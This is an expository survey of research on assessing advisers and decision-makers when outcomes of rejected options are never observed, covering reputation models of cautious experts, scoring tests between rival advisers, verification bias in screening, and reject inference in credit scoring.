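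The adviser starts with a reputation of 0.31. She releases a project, the worker uses the standard method, and it fails. The failure confirms her warning, and her reputation rises to 0.36. The next worker has the know-how and would also use the standard method, because it is worth 0.246 to them, compared with 0.240 for the intensive method. The adviser withholds the project. By the following round the know-how is gone, which lowers the value of the standard method to 0.236. Her reputation is unchanged, and she releases the next project with the same warning. The worker chooses the intensive method.

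She gives up a profitable project to bring this about. Another test would leave her reputation unchanged on average, but she fears losing reputation more than she values gaining the same amount, so the uncertainty hurts her. Avoiding one test is not enough reason to wait. Lashkery and Lukyanov show that if the know-how survived the pause, she would prefer to release the project at once, because she would face the same test in the next round.

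Her protection may not last. In the example, an outside assessment of the warning reaches a finding once in every 100 projects on average. If the adviser is weak, 60% of these findings go against her. Once unfavourable findings outnumber favourable ones by one, her reputation falls below 0.33, and even a worker without the know-how goes back to the standard method. This takes five findings on average, or 500 projects. An able adviser gets mostly favourable findings and has a one-in-three chance of never facing the standard method again.

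Lashkery and Lukyanov prove only that this behaviour can occur, using one set of numbers and others close to it. It also depends on the adviser being able to block a project altogether, since silence would not protect her if workers could get the same assignments without her. The example is still a useful warning about record-keeping, because the firm keeps every past result on file but loses the cheap method of adding new ones.

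### When more effort makes a failure more damaging

A client's careful work can reveal the quality of advice. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), in *Endogenous Vindication*, study projects that succeed only if the idea is sound and the client puts in enough effort. A failure reflects worse on the adviser when the client worked hard, because poor execution is then a less likely cause.

Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be able or weak, and that 90% of the projects an able adviser recommends are sound, compared with 60% of a weak adviser's. A success raises her reputation to 0.60 however hard the client works. A failure lowers it to 0.44 if the client works hard enough for half of sound projects to succeed, and to 0.35 if the client works hard enough for 80% to succeed.

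Making it easier for clients to work hard can therefore lead the adviser to give less advice. Each project becomes more valuable, but a failure does more harm to her career, and she may permanently stop recommending projects. Lowering a fixed cost of starting a project can't have this effect in the model, because it doesn't change how hard clients work. The harmful effect appears only if the adviser is strongly averse to risk in her future income. If her payoff rises in proportion to her reputation, she recommends every favourable project that clients would carry out. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that the effect is possible, but don't claim that it is common.

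They also consider what happens if people occasionally get information about the adviser's other, routine work. As long as these reports keep arriving, they eventually reveal whether she is able, even if she never makes another recommendation. But when reports are rare this can take a very long time, and clients don't recover what they lost while waiting.

### Advisers who know how good they are

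Apart from Liu and Sanyal's expert, the advisers in these models are as uncertain about their ability as everyone else. Chen (2015), in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, shows that this assumption can determine whether a manager takes too little risk or too much. In a well-known result by the economist Bengt Holmström, a manager who is unsure of her own ability takes too little. Chen finds that a manager who privately knows her ability always takes too much, whatever the shape of her payoff from reputation. A plausible reason is that confident people take more risks, so observers start to see caution as a sign of low ability.

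Paying such a manager after failures would make matters worse, since she already takes too many risks. If a project's quality could be verified, a manager who is unsure of her ability would make the best choice, but one who knows her ability would still take too much risk.

Knowing their own type doesn't always make experts bold, however. In Liu and Sanyal's model, the less informed experts have this knowledge and still suppress some favourable signals. Camara and Dupuis also study experts who know their own ability, and find that the able ones are always honest but the poor ones become more cautious than before. With the numbers from the first example, a poor expert is fully honest only about products that people initially rate between 59% and 68%. Below that range, she sometimes hides a favourable signal.

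The difference may come from how the models define talent. In Holmström's model, a talented manager makes a project more likely to succeed. In the other two, talent only makes an adviser's judgement more accurate. When good and bad projects are equally common, talented and untalented advisers in these models receive favourable signals equally often, so saying "go" is a weaker sign of talent. A firm would need to know which description fits its advisers before choosing a remedy, and its record of launched projects may not be enough to determine this.

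### Rival experts

Hiring a second expert can help because the first can no longer be sure of keeping people away from the product. In the earlier example, an expert with an expected accuracy of 75% had a favourable indication about a product that people rated at 40%. Now an honest and equally well-regarded rival gives advice at the same time. If the first expert advises against the product and the rival recommends it, the two opinions cancel out. People still rate the product at 40%, which is enough for them to try it and discover the truth.

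The first expert believes the product is good, so she expects the rival to recommend it too. Her expected reputation from falsely advising against it drops from 0.53 to 0.39. Honest advice still gives her 0.47, so she now tells the truth.

Camara and Dupuis found that adding a rival, which makes the better-regarded expert honest, can make the less-regarded one dishonest. The expert with an expected accuracy of 65% was honest on her own because people would try the product whatever she said. If two such experts both advise against it, the audience's estimate falls to 16%, and nobody tries it. A false "don't" now has some chance of hiding the truth, which makes it slightly more attractive than honesty.

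Feedback that doesn't come from the experts avoids this problem. If some customers try the product regardless of what the experts say, and then publish reviews, the truth is more likely to come out after any advice. Camara and Dupuis prove that improving feedback in this way never narrows the range of products about which an expert can be honest.

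## Can an outsider tell whether the adviser or the decision-maker knows more?

People who can't check an adviser's record may still want to know whether she would do better than the person in charge. Voters face this question when an opposition party attacks the government's choices. They see what the government did, how it turned out and what the opposition recommended, but not how the opposition's alternative would have turned out. Babichenko asks whether an outsider with only this evidence can tell which side knows more.

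In the model, "knowing more" means knowing everything the other side knows, plus something else that sometimes changes which action is better. The outsider doesn't know how good the proposals are in general or how well informed either side is.

### When both sides simply do their best

Suppose a decision-maker and an adviser consider 300 proposals. As before, a success gains one unit, a failure loses one, and shelving a proposal does neither. Each side favours launching a proposal whenever it thinks success is more likely than failure. The table gives numbers for Babichenko's example, mentioned earlier, in which one record fits two different sets of facts.

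| Proposals | Decision-maker | Adviser | What the outsider sees | Would succeed, if the adviser knows more | Would succeed, if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Shelves | "Stop" | Nothing | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | Shelves | "Go" | Nothing | 80 | 40 |
| 100 | Launches | "Go" | 80 successes, 20 failures | 80 | 80 |

If the adviser knows more, the decision-maker can't tell the 200 shelved proposals apart and gives each a 40% chance, but the adviser can tell the 100 hopeless ones from the 100 good ones. If the decision-maker knows more, the adviser can't tell the 200 recommended proposals apart and gives each a 60% chance, but the decision-maker can tell which half is worth launching.

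Following the adviser on the 100 disputed proposals would have gained 60 units in one case and lost 20 in the other. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, knowing the overall share of good proposals was enough to fill in what was missing. The share doesn't help here because it is the same in both cases, with 160 of the 300 proposals succeeding if tried.

### When every outcome is visible

Economists have studied a similar question about forecasters, such as two weather services that announce a chance of rain every day. Whatever they forecast, everyone can see whether it rained, so every forecast can be checked against the outcome.

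Even then, it is hard to test one forecaster alone. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that if a test never rejects a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, it is possible to produce forecasts that pass it whatever happens. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys the results that followed. A forecaster who knows only the test and nothing about the weather can pass, usually by choosing forecasts partly at random.

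An outsider can test two forecasters against each other. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, suggest looking at the periods when one forecaster gives an event a 40% chance and the other gives it 30%. The event can't happen at both rates in those periods, so with enough of them, at least one forecaster will be shown to be wrong. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The test may fail if the uninformed expert's forecasts stay close to the informed expert's, but then choosing the wrong expert does little harm.

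Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, rank two forecasters by the probability each gave to what happened. In one of their examples, it rains on half of all days, one forecaster always says 60%, and the other always says 10%. Each rainy day multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each dry day multiplies them by 0.4/0.9. After five rainy days and five dry ones, the odds are about 135 to 1, so the test quickly identifies the better forecaster even though neither is right.

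An outsider can't use this method on the 300 proposals. The two sides announce only "go" or "stop", and they disagree only about proposals that have no result.

### A test that both sides try to win

Babichenko therefore assumes that both sides know the outsider is judging them and care only about winning. He concentrates on scoring tests, which give each period a number that depends only on the decision, the advice and the observed result. The decision-maker wins if the long-run average is above zero, and the adviser wins if it is below. The rule for ties is fixed in advance.

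When there is one safe action and one risky one, an outsider can use a simple scoring test to tell whether the adviser or the decision-maker knows more, provided the adviser speaks first and the decision-maker hears her before acting. If their scores are tied, the result counts in the adviser's favor.

| Adviser | Decision-maker | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" or "stop" | Shelves | None | 0 |
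| "Go" | Launches | Success | −1 |
| "Go" | Launches | Failure | +1 |
| "Stop" | Launches | Success | +1 |
| "Stop" | Launches | Failure | −1 |

The decision-maker gains a point when a launch shows that the advice was wrong and loses one when it shows that the advice was right. He can also avoid this test by shelving the proposal.

Suppose the adviser knows more about the 300 proposals. She says "stop" to the 100 hopeless ones and "go" to the other 200, of which 160 would succeed. Launching a proposal she recommends earns the decision-maker −0.6 points on average, and launching one she rejects earns −1. His best choice is to shelve everything and score zero, and the adviser wins the tie.

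Suppose instead that the decision-maker knows more. The adviser says "go" to the 200 proposals she rates at 60% and "stop" to the 100 she rates at 40%. He knows half of the 200 have only a 40% chance, so he launches only those 100. Of these, 60 fail and 40 succeed, so he scores 20 points and wins.

Changing her advice would not help the adviser. If she said "stop" to the 200, the decision-maker would launch the promising half and score 80 − 20 = 60. If she also said "go" to the remaining 100, he would launch those too and score another 20. Saying "stop" protects an adviser's reputation only if people stay away, but here the decision-maker can launch anyway, and wants to whenever he thinks she is wrong.

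When both sides behaved honestly and did their best, the decision-maker launched only proposals that the adviser also favoured, which hid evidence about who knew more. Competing in the test gives him a reason to launch the proposals he knows she is mistaken about, and those launches produce that evidence.

But the test works only if the parties are competing. On the honest record in the first table, the 100 launches would score 20 − 80 = −60, whichever side knew more. An outsider who applied the test to two people simply doing their jobs would always choose the adviser.

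### When the decision-maker acts first

If the decision-maker acts first and the adviser responds, as an opposition party often does, the same scores no longer work, whoever wins ties.

If ties go to the adviser, she can win without knowing anything by tossing a coin to choose between "go" and "stop" whenever the decision-maker launches a proposal. Each success or failure then scores −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the average score is zero however well he chooses.

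If ties go to the decision-maker, he can win by never launching a proposal, even if he knows nothing. The adviser may know that 160 of the shelved proposals would have succeeded, but she has no way to prove it.

A test doesn't work if it takes a point from the decision-maker whenever he shelves a proposal and the adviser then says "go". She could say "go" after every refusal, at no risk, and he would lose points even for shelving hopeless proposals. Babichenko proves that no other choice of scores solves the problem. To have any chance of working, a scoring test would have to give the decision-maker at least zero for shelving and let him win ties, so an ignorant decision-maker could always win by shelving every proposal.

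No scoring test works when both actions have uncertain results, whichever side moves first. As with the coin toss, the side that moves second can always secure a score of zero without any knowledge, so ties must go to the side that moves first. The test must then separate situations where one action is better from those where the other is. Which action is better depends on the results of both, but each score can use only one result. If the safe action has a known value, the result of launching is enough to show whether launching was better than shelving.

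### When both choose at once

If neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, a scoring test can identify the better-informed side with any number of actions. Babichenko's scores for two actions require positive payoffs, so this example assigns payoffs of 1 to a failure, 2 to shelving and 3 to a success. The decision-maker, who wins ties, scores the payoff if he and the adviser choose the same action, and minus the payoff if they choose differently. He tries to match her choice and she tries to avoid a match, so both have to be unpredictable.

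Let *q* be the probability that he launches a proposal, and *e* the average payoff from launching it, given what the adviser knows. If she says "go", his expected score is

*qe* − 2(1 − *q*),

and if she says "stop", it is the same number with the opposite sign. She can always choose the negative one unless both are zero, which requires

*q* = 2/(2 + *e*).

A decision-maker who knows everything the adviser knows can calculate this probability for each proposal, score zero on average and win the tie. But suppose the adviser can tell that, of the 200 proposals that look the same to him, half are hopeless and half have an 80% chance of success. He should launch 67% of the hopeless ones and 43% of the good ones, but he can't tell which are which. The best he can do is launch 43% of all 200, which gives him an average score of about −0.23 over the full 300, so the adviser wins.

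This test needs a lot of data. In a version with a fixed number of periods *T*, the decision-maker wins if his total score is at least −*T*^(3/4), which allows for bad luck. If a better-informed adviser can push the average score down to −δ, the proof shows that she will very probably win once *T* reaches 16/δ⁴. That is about 5,500 proposals when δ is 0.23, and 160,000 when it is 0.1. A shorter record might be enough in practice, but a government or a board makes far fewer big decisions than either figure.

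### What the test does to decisions

In the test where the adviser spoke first, the decision-maker proved he knew more by launching 100 proposals he expected to fail. Launching them lost 20 units, whereas launching the 100 promising ones would have gained 60.

The test with simultaneous choices can lower the decision-maker's payoff even more. Suppose everyone knows that one action yields 9 and the other yields 1. To stay unpredictable when the payoffs are so unequal, the decision-maker takes the better action only one time in ten, so he averages 1.8 instead of 9.

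Babichenko proves that when there are two actions and both sides choose at once, no scoring test that always identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half of what the decision-maker would earn by choosing well. The decision-maker could earn that half by tossing a coin between the two actions.

To see why, suppose the safe action pays 100, while the risky one pays 1,000,000 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. Any test that works either leads to much worse decisions than a coin toss or makes the decision-maker launch with probability

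1/(1 + *L*),

where *L* is never negative and changes in a straight line as the chance of success rises from 0 to 1. When that chance is 1%, launching pays about 10,000 on average, so he must launch at least about half the time to earn half of what he could. This means that *L* can be at most about 1. But a straight line that never goes below zero can't fall steeply between 0% and 1%, so *L* is also at most about 1 when launching is certain to fail. He then still launches almost half the time, and earns about 51 instead of 100.

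One way around this is to score only proposals 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and give the decision-maker a small reward for good results on all the others. The tests become so rare that they have almost no effect on average results, but they never stop, so the outsider can eventually identify the better-informed side with a probability as close to 1 as the outsider likes. This is not a scoring test, because it treats some periods differently from others. It is also extremely slow. If the outsider needed 5,500 tests, the last would come at about proposal 30 million.

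Even this workaround fails if the decision-maker acts first. Babichenko shows that no test with stable behaviour on both sides can then identify the better-informed side while the decision-maker always takes the action he thinks best. It is still unknown how much tests other than scoring tests could achieve if he sometimes took actions he thought were worse.

### Forecasts and taking turns

These difficulties arise partly because the adviser and the decision-maker say so little. Babichenko suggests asking both to forecast the result of each action the decision-maker takes, then comparing their average squared errors. If the decision-maker knows more about the 300 proposals, he gives the launched ones an 80% chance of success and the adviser gives them 60%. Since 80% succeed, his average squared error is 0.16 and hers is 0.20.

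Forecasts are less useful to an outsider if the adviser knows more. Both sides then give the launched proposals an 80% chance of success, and their forecast errors are equal. The adviser's extra knowledge is about the shelved proposals, so it would show only if the decision-maker launched some of those too.

A simpler remedy is to let the two sides take turns in charge. If each decided on 300 proposals like these and honestly tried to choose well, the decision-maker would launch 100 and gain 60 units. The adviser would launch 200, gaining 120 units if she knew more than he did and 40 if she knew less. An outsider could compare the totals, and neither side would need to make bad decisions to prove a point.

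Taking turns would also help when each side knows something the other doesn't, which is usual among colleagues. Babichenko's theorems don't cover that case, but the totals would still show whose decisions earned more, as long as both sides faced similar proposals.

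## Can the missing outcomes be filled in from recorded facts?

Most firms keep records of the cases they turned down, and several statistical methods use these records to estimate the missing outcomes. Most of these methods assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that refused cases would have turned out like accepted cases with the same recorded facts. This assumption is easiest to defend when someone has checked a few of the refused cases.

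### Tests whose negative results nobody checks

Researchers judge a medical screening test by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. Verification bias distorts estimates of both, because patients who test negative seldom have the biopsy that would show whether they are ill. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a made-up example of 500 patients who had a scan for cancer.

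| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Of the 55 patients whose biopsy found cancer, 50 had an abnormal scan, for an apparent sensitivity of 91%. Of the 60 whose biopsy found none, 35 had a normal scan, for an apparent specificity of 58%. Both figures are misleading, because 75% of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy and only 10% of those with normal scans did. The patients without a biopsy include most of the cancers the scan missed and most of the healthy people it correctly cleared, so the apparent sensitivity is too high and the apparent specificity is too low.

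The Begg and Greenes correction scales each row up to its full size. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans should have it. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so about 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans should have it. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, so the scan misses more than four in ten cancers, although it had seemed to catch nearly all of them. The corrected specificity is 350/383, or 91%.

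The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If *D* means having the disease, the sensitivity is

P(positive | *D*) = P(positive) P(*D* | positive) / [P(positive) P(*D* | positive) + P(negative) P(*D* | negative)].

Everyone had the scan, so the shares of positive and negative results are known. The disease rate after each result is known only for patients who had a biopsy. If the decision to biopsy depended only on the scan result, those patients are representative of all patients with the same result, and their disease rates can be used in the formula.

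Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, point out that this can't work if nobody who tests negative gets checked. They repeat the standard advice to give the definitive test to a random sample of people who test negative. In the prostate screening trial they analysed, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. Only one had a biopsy, because software had flagged a lesion on his scan, so the formula would assign his result to the other 220.

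### Trying some of the "stops"

The same arithmetic works for the adviser who judged 1,000 proposals, with "go" as the positive test and a good proposal as the condition to detect. The decision-maker obeyed all 400 "stops", so there were no recorded outcomes from that group to scale up. Suppose the firm now launches 40 of the 400, chosen at random, and 16 succeed. At that 40% success rate, an estimated 160 of the 400 were good. The estimated share of good proposals that the adviser let through is then 540/700, or 77%, and the estimated share of bad ones stopped is 240/300, or 80%. Both estimates match the true values. The 40 launches lost the firm a net 8 units, because 24 failed and 16 succeeded.

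Forty launches are a small sample. A rough 95% interval for the number of good proposals among the 400 is 102 to 218, which puts the share of good proposals let through between 71% and 84%. Without the trial, that share could have been anywhere from 57% to 100%. The firm would therefore know far more about the adviser, but it still couldn't be quite sure that obeying "stop" is better than ignoring it, because the net gain from obeying lies between −36 and +196 units.

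The proposals must be chosen by lot. If a manager picked the 40 most promising proposals and 28 succeeded, the same calculation would give 280 good proposals among the 400. Obeying "stop" would seem to have lost 160 units, when it had gained 80.

### When there are few mistakes to find

The correction becomes unreliable when checks of negative results find very few missed cases. In the example of 500 patients, the 40 biopsies after a normal scan found five cancers, which gave a corrected sensitivity of 57%. If they had found only one, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%.

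The same 2008 paper reports a simulation of this problem, in which 5,000 people took a screening test and 10% had the disease. The test's true AUC was 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen sick person had a 75% chance of getting a higher result than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. When 10% of people had the definitive examination, mostly those with high results, the corrected AUC averaged close to 0.75 over 2,000 runs. But the middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 0.577, which would make the test nearly worthless, to 0.860, which would make it very good.

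Examining more people narrowed the range only if the extra examinations found more missed cases. With 60% examined in the simulation, the range shrank to 0.713–0.786. When the 60% examined included almost nobody with a low result, the range widened to 0.552–0.819. A published study of a self-collected test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have cut that to 70%.

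The firm that tried 40 "stops" is in a better position. Each success it found counts as ten proposals, but the firm already knew of 540 good ones, so one lucky launch changes the estimate by only about a percentage point.

### Using the rest of the file

A firm that has never launched a proposal marked "stop" may still have launched similar ones. Suppose the file for the 1,000 proposals also records whether each was for the home market or a foreign one.

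| Market | Proposals | Launched | Succeeded | Success rate of launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 600 | 540 | 522 | 96.7% |
| Foreign | 400 | 60 | 18 | 30% |

*Imputation* predicts an outcome for every proposal from its recorded features. Let μ(*X*) be the success rate of launched proposals with features *X*, and let *n* be the number of proposals. The estimated share of good proposals is

(1/*n*) × sum of μ(*Xᵢ*).

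Here that gives 580 good proposals in the home market and 120 abroad, or 70% of all proposals, which is the true figure. Analysts often use *multiple imputation*, which fills each gap several times with random draws from the predicted outcomes. The spread of the resulting estimates shows some of the uncertainty that a single filled-in value would hide.

*Inverse-probability weighting* uses only the observed outcomes, but counts each one more heavily if launches of that kind were rare. Let *e*(*X*) be the share of proposals with features *X* that the firm launched, and let *A* be 1 for a launch and 0 otherwise. If *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimate is

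(1/*n*) × sum of *AᵢYᵢ* / *e*(*Xᵢ*).

Each home success counts as 600/540, or 1.11 successes, and each foreign one as 400/60, or 6.67. The total is again exactly 700 because the file has only two categories. With hundreds of recorded facts, imputation requires a good model of which proposals succeed, and weighting requires a good model of which proposals the firm launched.

*Doubly robust estimation* combines them, and is right if either model is right:

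(1/*n*) × sum of [μ(*Xᵢ*) + *Aᵢ*(*Yᵢ* − μ(*Xᵢ*)) / *e*(*Xᵢ*)].

Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts a 90% success rate in both markets, for a total of 900 successes. The home launches produced 36 more successes than predicted, which weighting increases to 40. The foreign launches produced 36 fewer, which weighting increases to 240. The estimate becomes 900 + 40 − 240 = 700. If the predicted success rates were right but the launch probabilities were wrong, the estimate would still be 700 because there would be no prediction errors to weight. But if the analyst predicted 90% in both markets and also wrongly assumed that the firm launched 60% of proposals in each, the weighted errors would cancel and the estimate would stay at 900.

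None of these methods can detect judgement that the file doesn't record. Suppose the adviser could tell good foreign proposals from bad ones, so that only 34, instead of 102, of the 340 stopped foreign proposals would have succeeded. The file would look the same, and all three methods would still give 700.

### Cases that never get a chance

Suppose the firm had never launched a foreign proposal. Weighting would then require dividing by zero. Imputation would need a foreign success rate, which the analyst could get only by assuming that foreign proposals resemble home ones in some way. Doubly robust estimation would have no foreign prediction errors to correct, so it would keep the imputed guess.

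Rare launches are nearly as bad. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, measures the loss with a standard formula for the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 60 foreign launches, the 600 outcomes are worth about 300 equally weighted ones. If the firm had made only four foreign launches, each would count as 100 proposals, and the resulting total of 544 outcomes would be worth about 25 equally weighted ones.

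### Reject inference

For decades, lenders have tried to fill in the missing repayment outcomes of refused applicants. The crudest method counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. *Extrapolation* fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to label each refused applicant good or bad, and then fits a new model to everyone. *Re-weighting* sorts applicants into bands by their chance of acceptance. If a band has *A* accepted applicants and *R* refused ones, each accepted applicant gets a weight of (*A* + *R*)/*A*, which is inverse-probability weighting. *Parcelling* also works band by band, but lets the analyst assume that refused applicants default more often than accepted ones in the same band, and choose how much more often.

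In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), the statisticians Hand and Henley concluded that knowing the characteristics of refused applicants does not help unless the analyst adds further assumptions. For example, an analyst may see from a lender's files that it mostly refused young people with short work histories, but can't tell from them how many of those people would have repaid.

Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, explain another of Hand and Henley's objections, that re-weighting gives biased results if the old acceptance rule used facts that affect repayment but are left out of the new model. For example, if the old rule refused people with court judgments for debt and the new model ignores judgments, accepted and refused applicants who have the same data in the new model are not really alike.

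Crook and Banasik could test the methods because one lender gave credit to almost everyone who applied during a period in 1997 and recorded whom it would normally have refused. A model trained only on the normally accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.782 when tested on all applicants. Re-weighting lowered this to 0.777. A model trained on everyone reached 0.784, so even knowing the normally refused applicants' outcomes would hardly have improved the lender's ranking.

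The researchers then imitated stricter lenders. For a lender that accepted only the safest fifth of applicants, re-weighting lowered the AUC from 0.782 to 0.737, while training on all applicants would have given 0.805. They called extrapolation "both useless and harmless". It has little effect because the old model produces the new labels, so a model fitted to them is much the same as the old one.

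Judging a model's accuracy was the larger problem. The strict lender's model classified 89% of accepted applicants correctly but only 70% of all applicants. A lender who tested it only on accepted applicants would have overestimated its accuracy by 19 percentage points.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found the same contrast at Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those borrowers defaulted, compared with 39% of the borrowers it accepted in the usual way. The researchers trained models on the usual data, handling refused applicants in different ways, and tested them on the random sample. The table shows the average default rate if each model accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants it rated safest.

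| Treatment of refused applicants | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Count all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Extrapolation | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Re-weighting | 23.5% |
| Label only a selected few | 22.1% |

The last row is the researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning. Labelling fewer applicants worked better because a model trained on accepted applicants mislabels some of the refused ones, and those wrong labels do harm.

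Kozodoi and colleagues gained more by changing how they evaluated a model. They used an existing model's default probabilities to draw a random outcome for each refused applicant, then measured the new model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. The estimated default rate was typically off by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when testing on accepted applicants alone and 3.2 with re-weighting. A doubly robust estimate was off by 11.7 points. Its guarantee requires at least one accurate model, which is hard to achieve with 2,409 recorded facts per applicant.

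Monedo was a favourable place to try these methods because it approved loans automatically, so its decisions depended mostly on recorded facts. The results are a weaker guide to a bank where loan officers meet applicants and overrule the computer.

### Allowing for what the decision-maker saw

The economist James Heckman published a model in 1979 that allows for unrecorded information. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, write it as two equations, which for a lender would be

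approve if *a*(*X*) + *u* > 0

repayment = *b*(*X*) + *z*.

Here *a*(*X*) and *b*(*X*) are scores calculated from the record, and *u* and *z* stand for everything not in the record. Heckman assumed that *u* and *z* follow a joint normal distribution. If the officer's unrecorded impressions help predict repayment, *u* and *z* tend to be high together.

An applicant whose record gave them little chance of approval must have impressed the officer in some other way to get the loan. With *u* measured in standard deviations, its average among approved applicants is

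λ = φ(*a*) / Φ(*a*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left, which equals the chance of approval. For applicants with a 90% chance, λ is about 0.2. For those with a 10% chance, it is about 1.75.

The average repayment of approved applicants is therefore *b*(*X*) + *c*λ, where *c* measures how strongly *u* and *z* move together. The analyst first models approvals to calculate λ, then includes λ in the model of repayments to estimate *c*. If applicants approved despite a low chance of approval repay better than their records suggest, *c* is positive, and refused applicants would have repaid worse than their records suggest. If *c* is zero, the outcomes are missing at random.

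λ is computed from the same record as *b*(*X*), which makes the two hard to separate. A recorded fact that affects approval but not repayment would help. Which officer happened to receive the application might be such a fact, if officers differ in leniency. Without one, the data can separate λ from *b*(*X*) only because λ follows a particular curve, and that curve comes from the bell-curve assumption. Balachandar and colleagues describe the model without further constraints as only weakly identified.

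In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, Heckman's model predicted very poorly when the lender relied on recorded facts alone. It did better than their method only when staff overrode more than 20% of the computer's decisions. With Monedo's data, its best version gave a default rate of 23.8%, almost the same as the rate from ignoring refused applicants.

Another approach uses a *shadow variable*, a recorded fact that predicts the outcome but has no further influence on the decision once the outcome and the other recorded facts are taken into account. Bücker found no usable shadow variable in two sets of credit data, and argues that this was to be expected because a lender will use any fact that helps predict repayment, so that fact affects the decision too. Even a valid shadow variable is of little use if it predicts the outcome only weakly, because a very wide range of answers will then fit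 the data.

### Trusting the experts when they agree

If the file doesn't contain enough information to fill in the missing outcomes, an analyst may be able to use knowledge from elsewhere. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose using experts' agreement for the cases that never get an outcome. The analyst models the experts' decisions to estimate how likely they are to take the risky action in each case. If the estimate is below 5%, the analyst assumes the experts are right and records the outcome they expected. The analyst then uses weighting to account for the outcomes still missing.

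De-Arteaga and colleagues tried filling in missing outcomes for calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and if they don't investigate a call, the county doesn't learn whether the child was later placed outside the home. Filling in the missing outcomes made no difference to overall performance, because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss.

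The researchers then altered the data so that staff dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and filling in the outcomes of the dismissed calls corrected its errors. This shows that the method can pass on expert knowledge when the experts are right, which the altered data guaranteed.

If experts agree because they share a prejudice, the method records the prejudice as fact. It also can't be used to judge the experts. If an adviser always stopped foreign proposals and the firm filled in failures for all of them, the adviser would appear to have been right every time.

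### Knowing the overall rate

A known overall rate can also fill in the missing outcomes, as the 70% did for the 1,000 proposals. Balachandar and colleagues used one to study breast cancer among 54,746 British women under 45. About 51% had a mammogram over ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, based on national statistics, which implies a rate of about 1% among the women who had no mammogram.

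Without this constraint, the model's estimated risk of cancer rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical evidence. The same misleading pattern appeared among the women who had mammograms, because young women seldom have one unless they are at unusually high risk. With the constraint, the estimated risk rose with age. Among women without a mammogram who came back for a later visit, cancer was more common in the fifth the model had rated highest-risk (4.1%) than in the fifth it had rated lowest-risk (1.6%).

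The researchers also assumed that certain facts, such as height, affect a woman's chance of having a mammogram only through her risk of cancer. They did not assume this about facts such as race and income, which can affect access to care. If an analyst wrongly makes the assumption about such a fact, the model will underestimate the risk of women with poor access to care.

A small error in the overall rate can also greatly change the result. If the true rate in this group were 2.5% instead of 2%, the rate among women without a mammogram would be about 2%, twice the original estimate. If it were 1.5%, almost none of them would have cancer. If 75% of the firm's proposals were good instead of 70%, obeying "stop" would have lost 20 units instead of gaining 80. National statistics or an earlier year's results may easily be that far off for a particular group.

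### Asking what would have happened

Experts can also estimate missing outcomes case by case. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. Nobody could observe whether 1,429 of them would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew life support or because another crisis, such as organ failure, intervened. Three to five clinicians read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive. Most of their estimates were 1% or lower.

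The researchers trained models to predict recovery and varied how much influence the clinicians' estimates had. The models that gave those estimates more influence also gave extra weight to patients known to have done badly.

| Influence of clinicians' estimates | AUC, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from clinicians' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
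| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

All three models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well, so a hospital comparing only their AUCs would see no difference. But the model trained only on known outcomes gave the other patients much higher chances of recovery than the clinicians did. Bringing the predictions closer to the clinicians' estimates made them much too pessimistic about the patients with known outcomes. Of those patients, 68% recovered, and predicting 68% for each of them would have given a squared error of 0.218, slightly lower than that of the model moderately influenced by the clinicians' estimates.

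Shen and colleagues do not treat the clinicians' estimates as the truth. The clinicians may share the pessimism that led other doctors to withdraw treatment, and a model trained to match their estimates would reproduce it. If doctors then withdrew treatment because of the model's prediction, the patient's death would seem to confirm the prediction, even though nobody had tested whether the patient would have survived with treatment.

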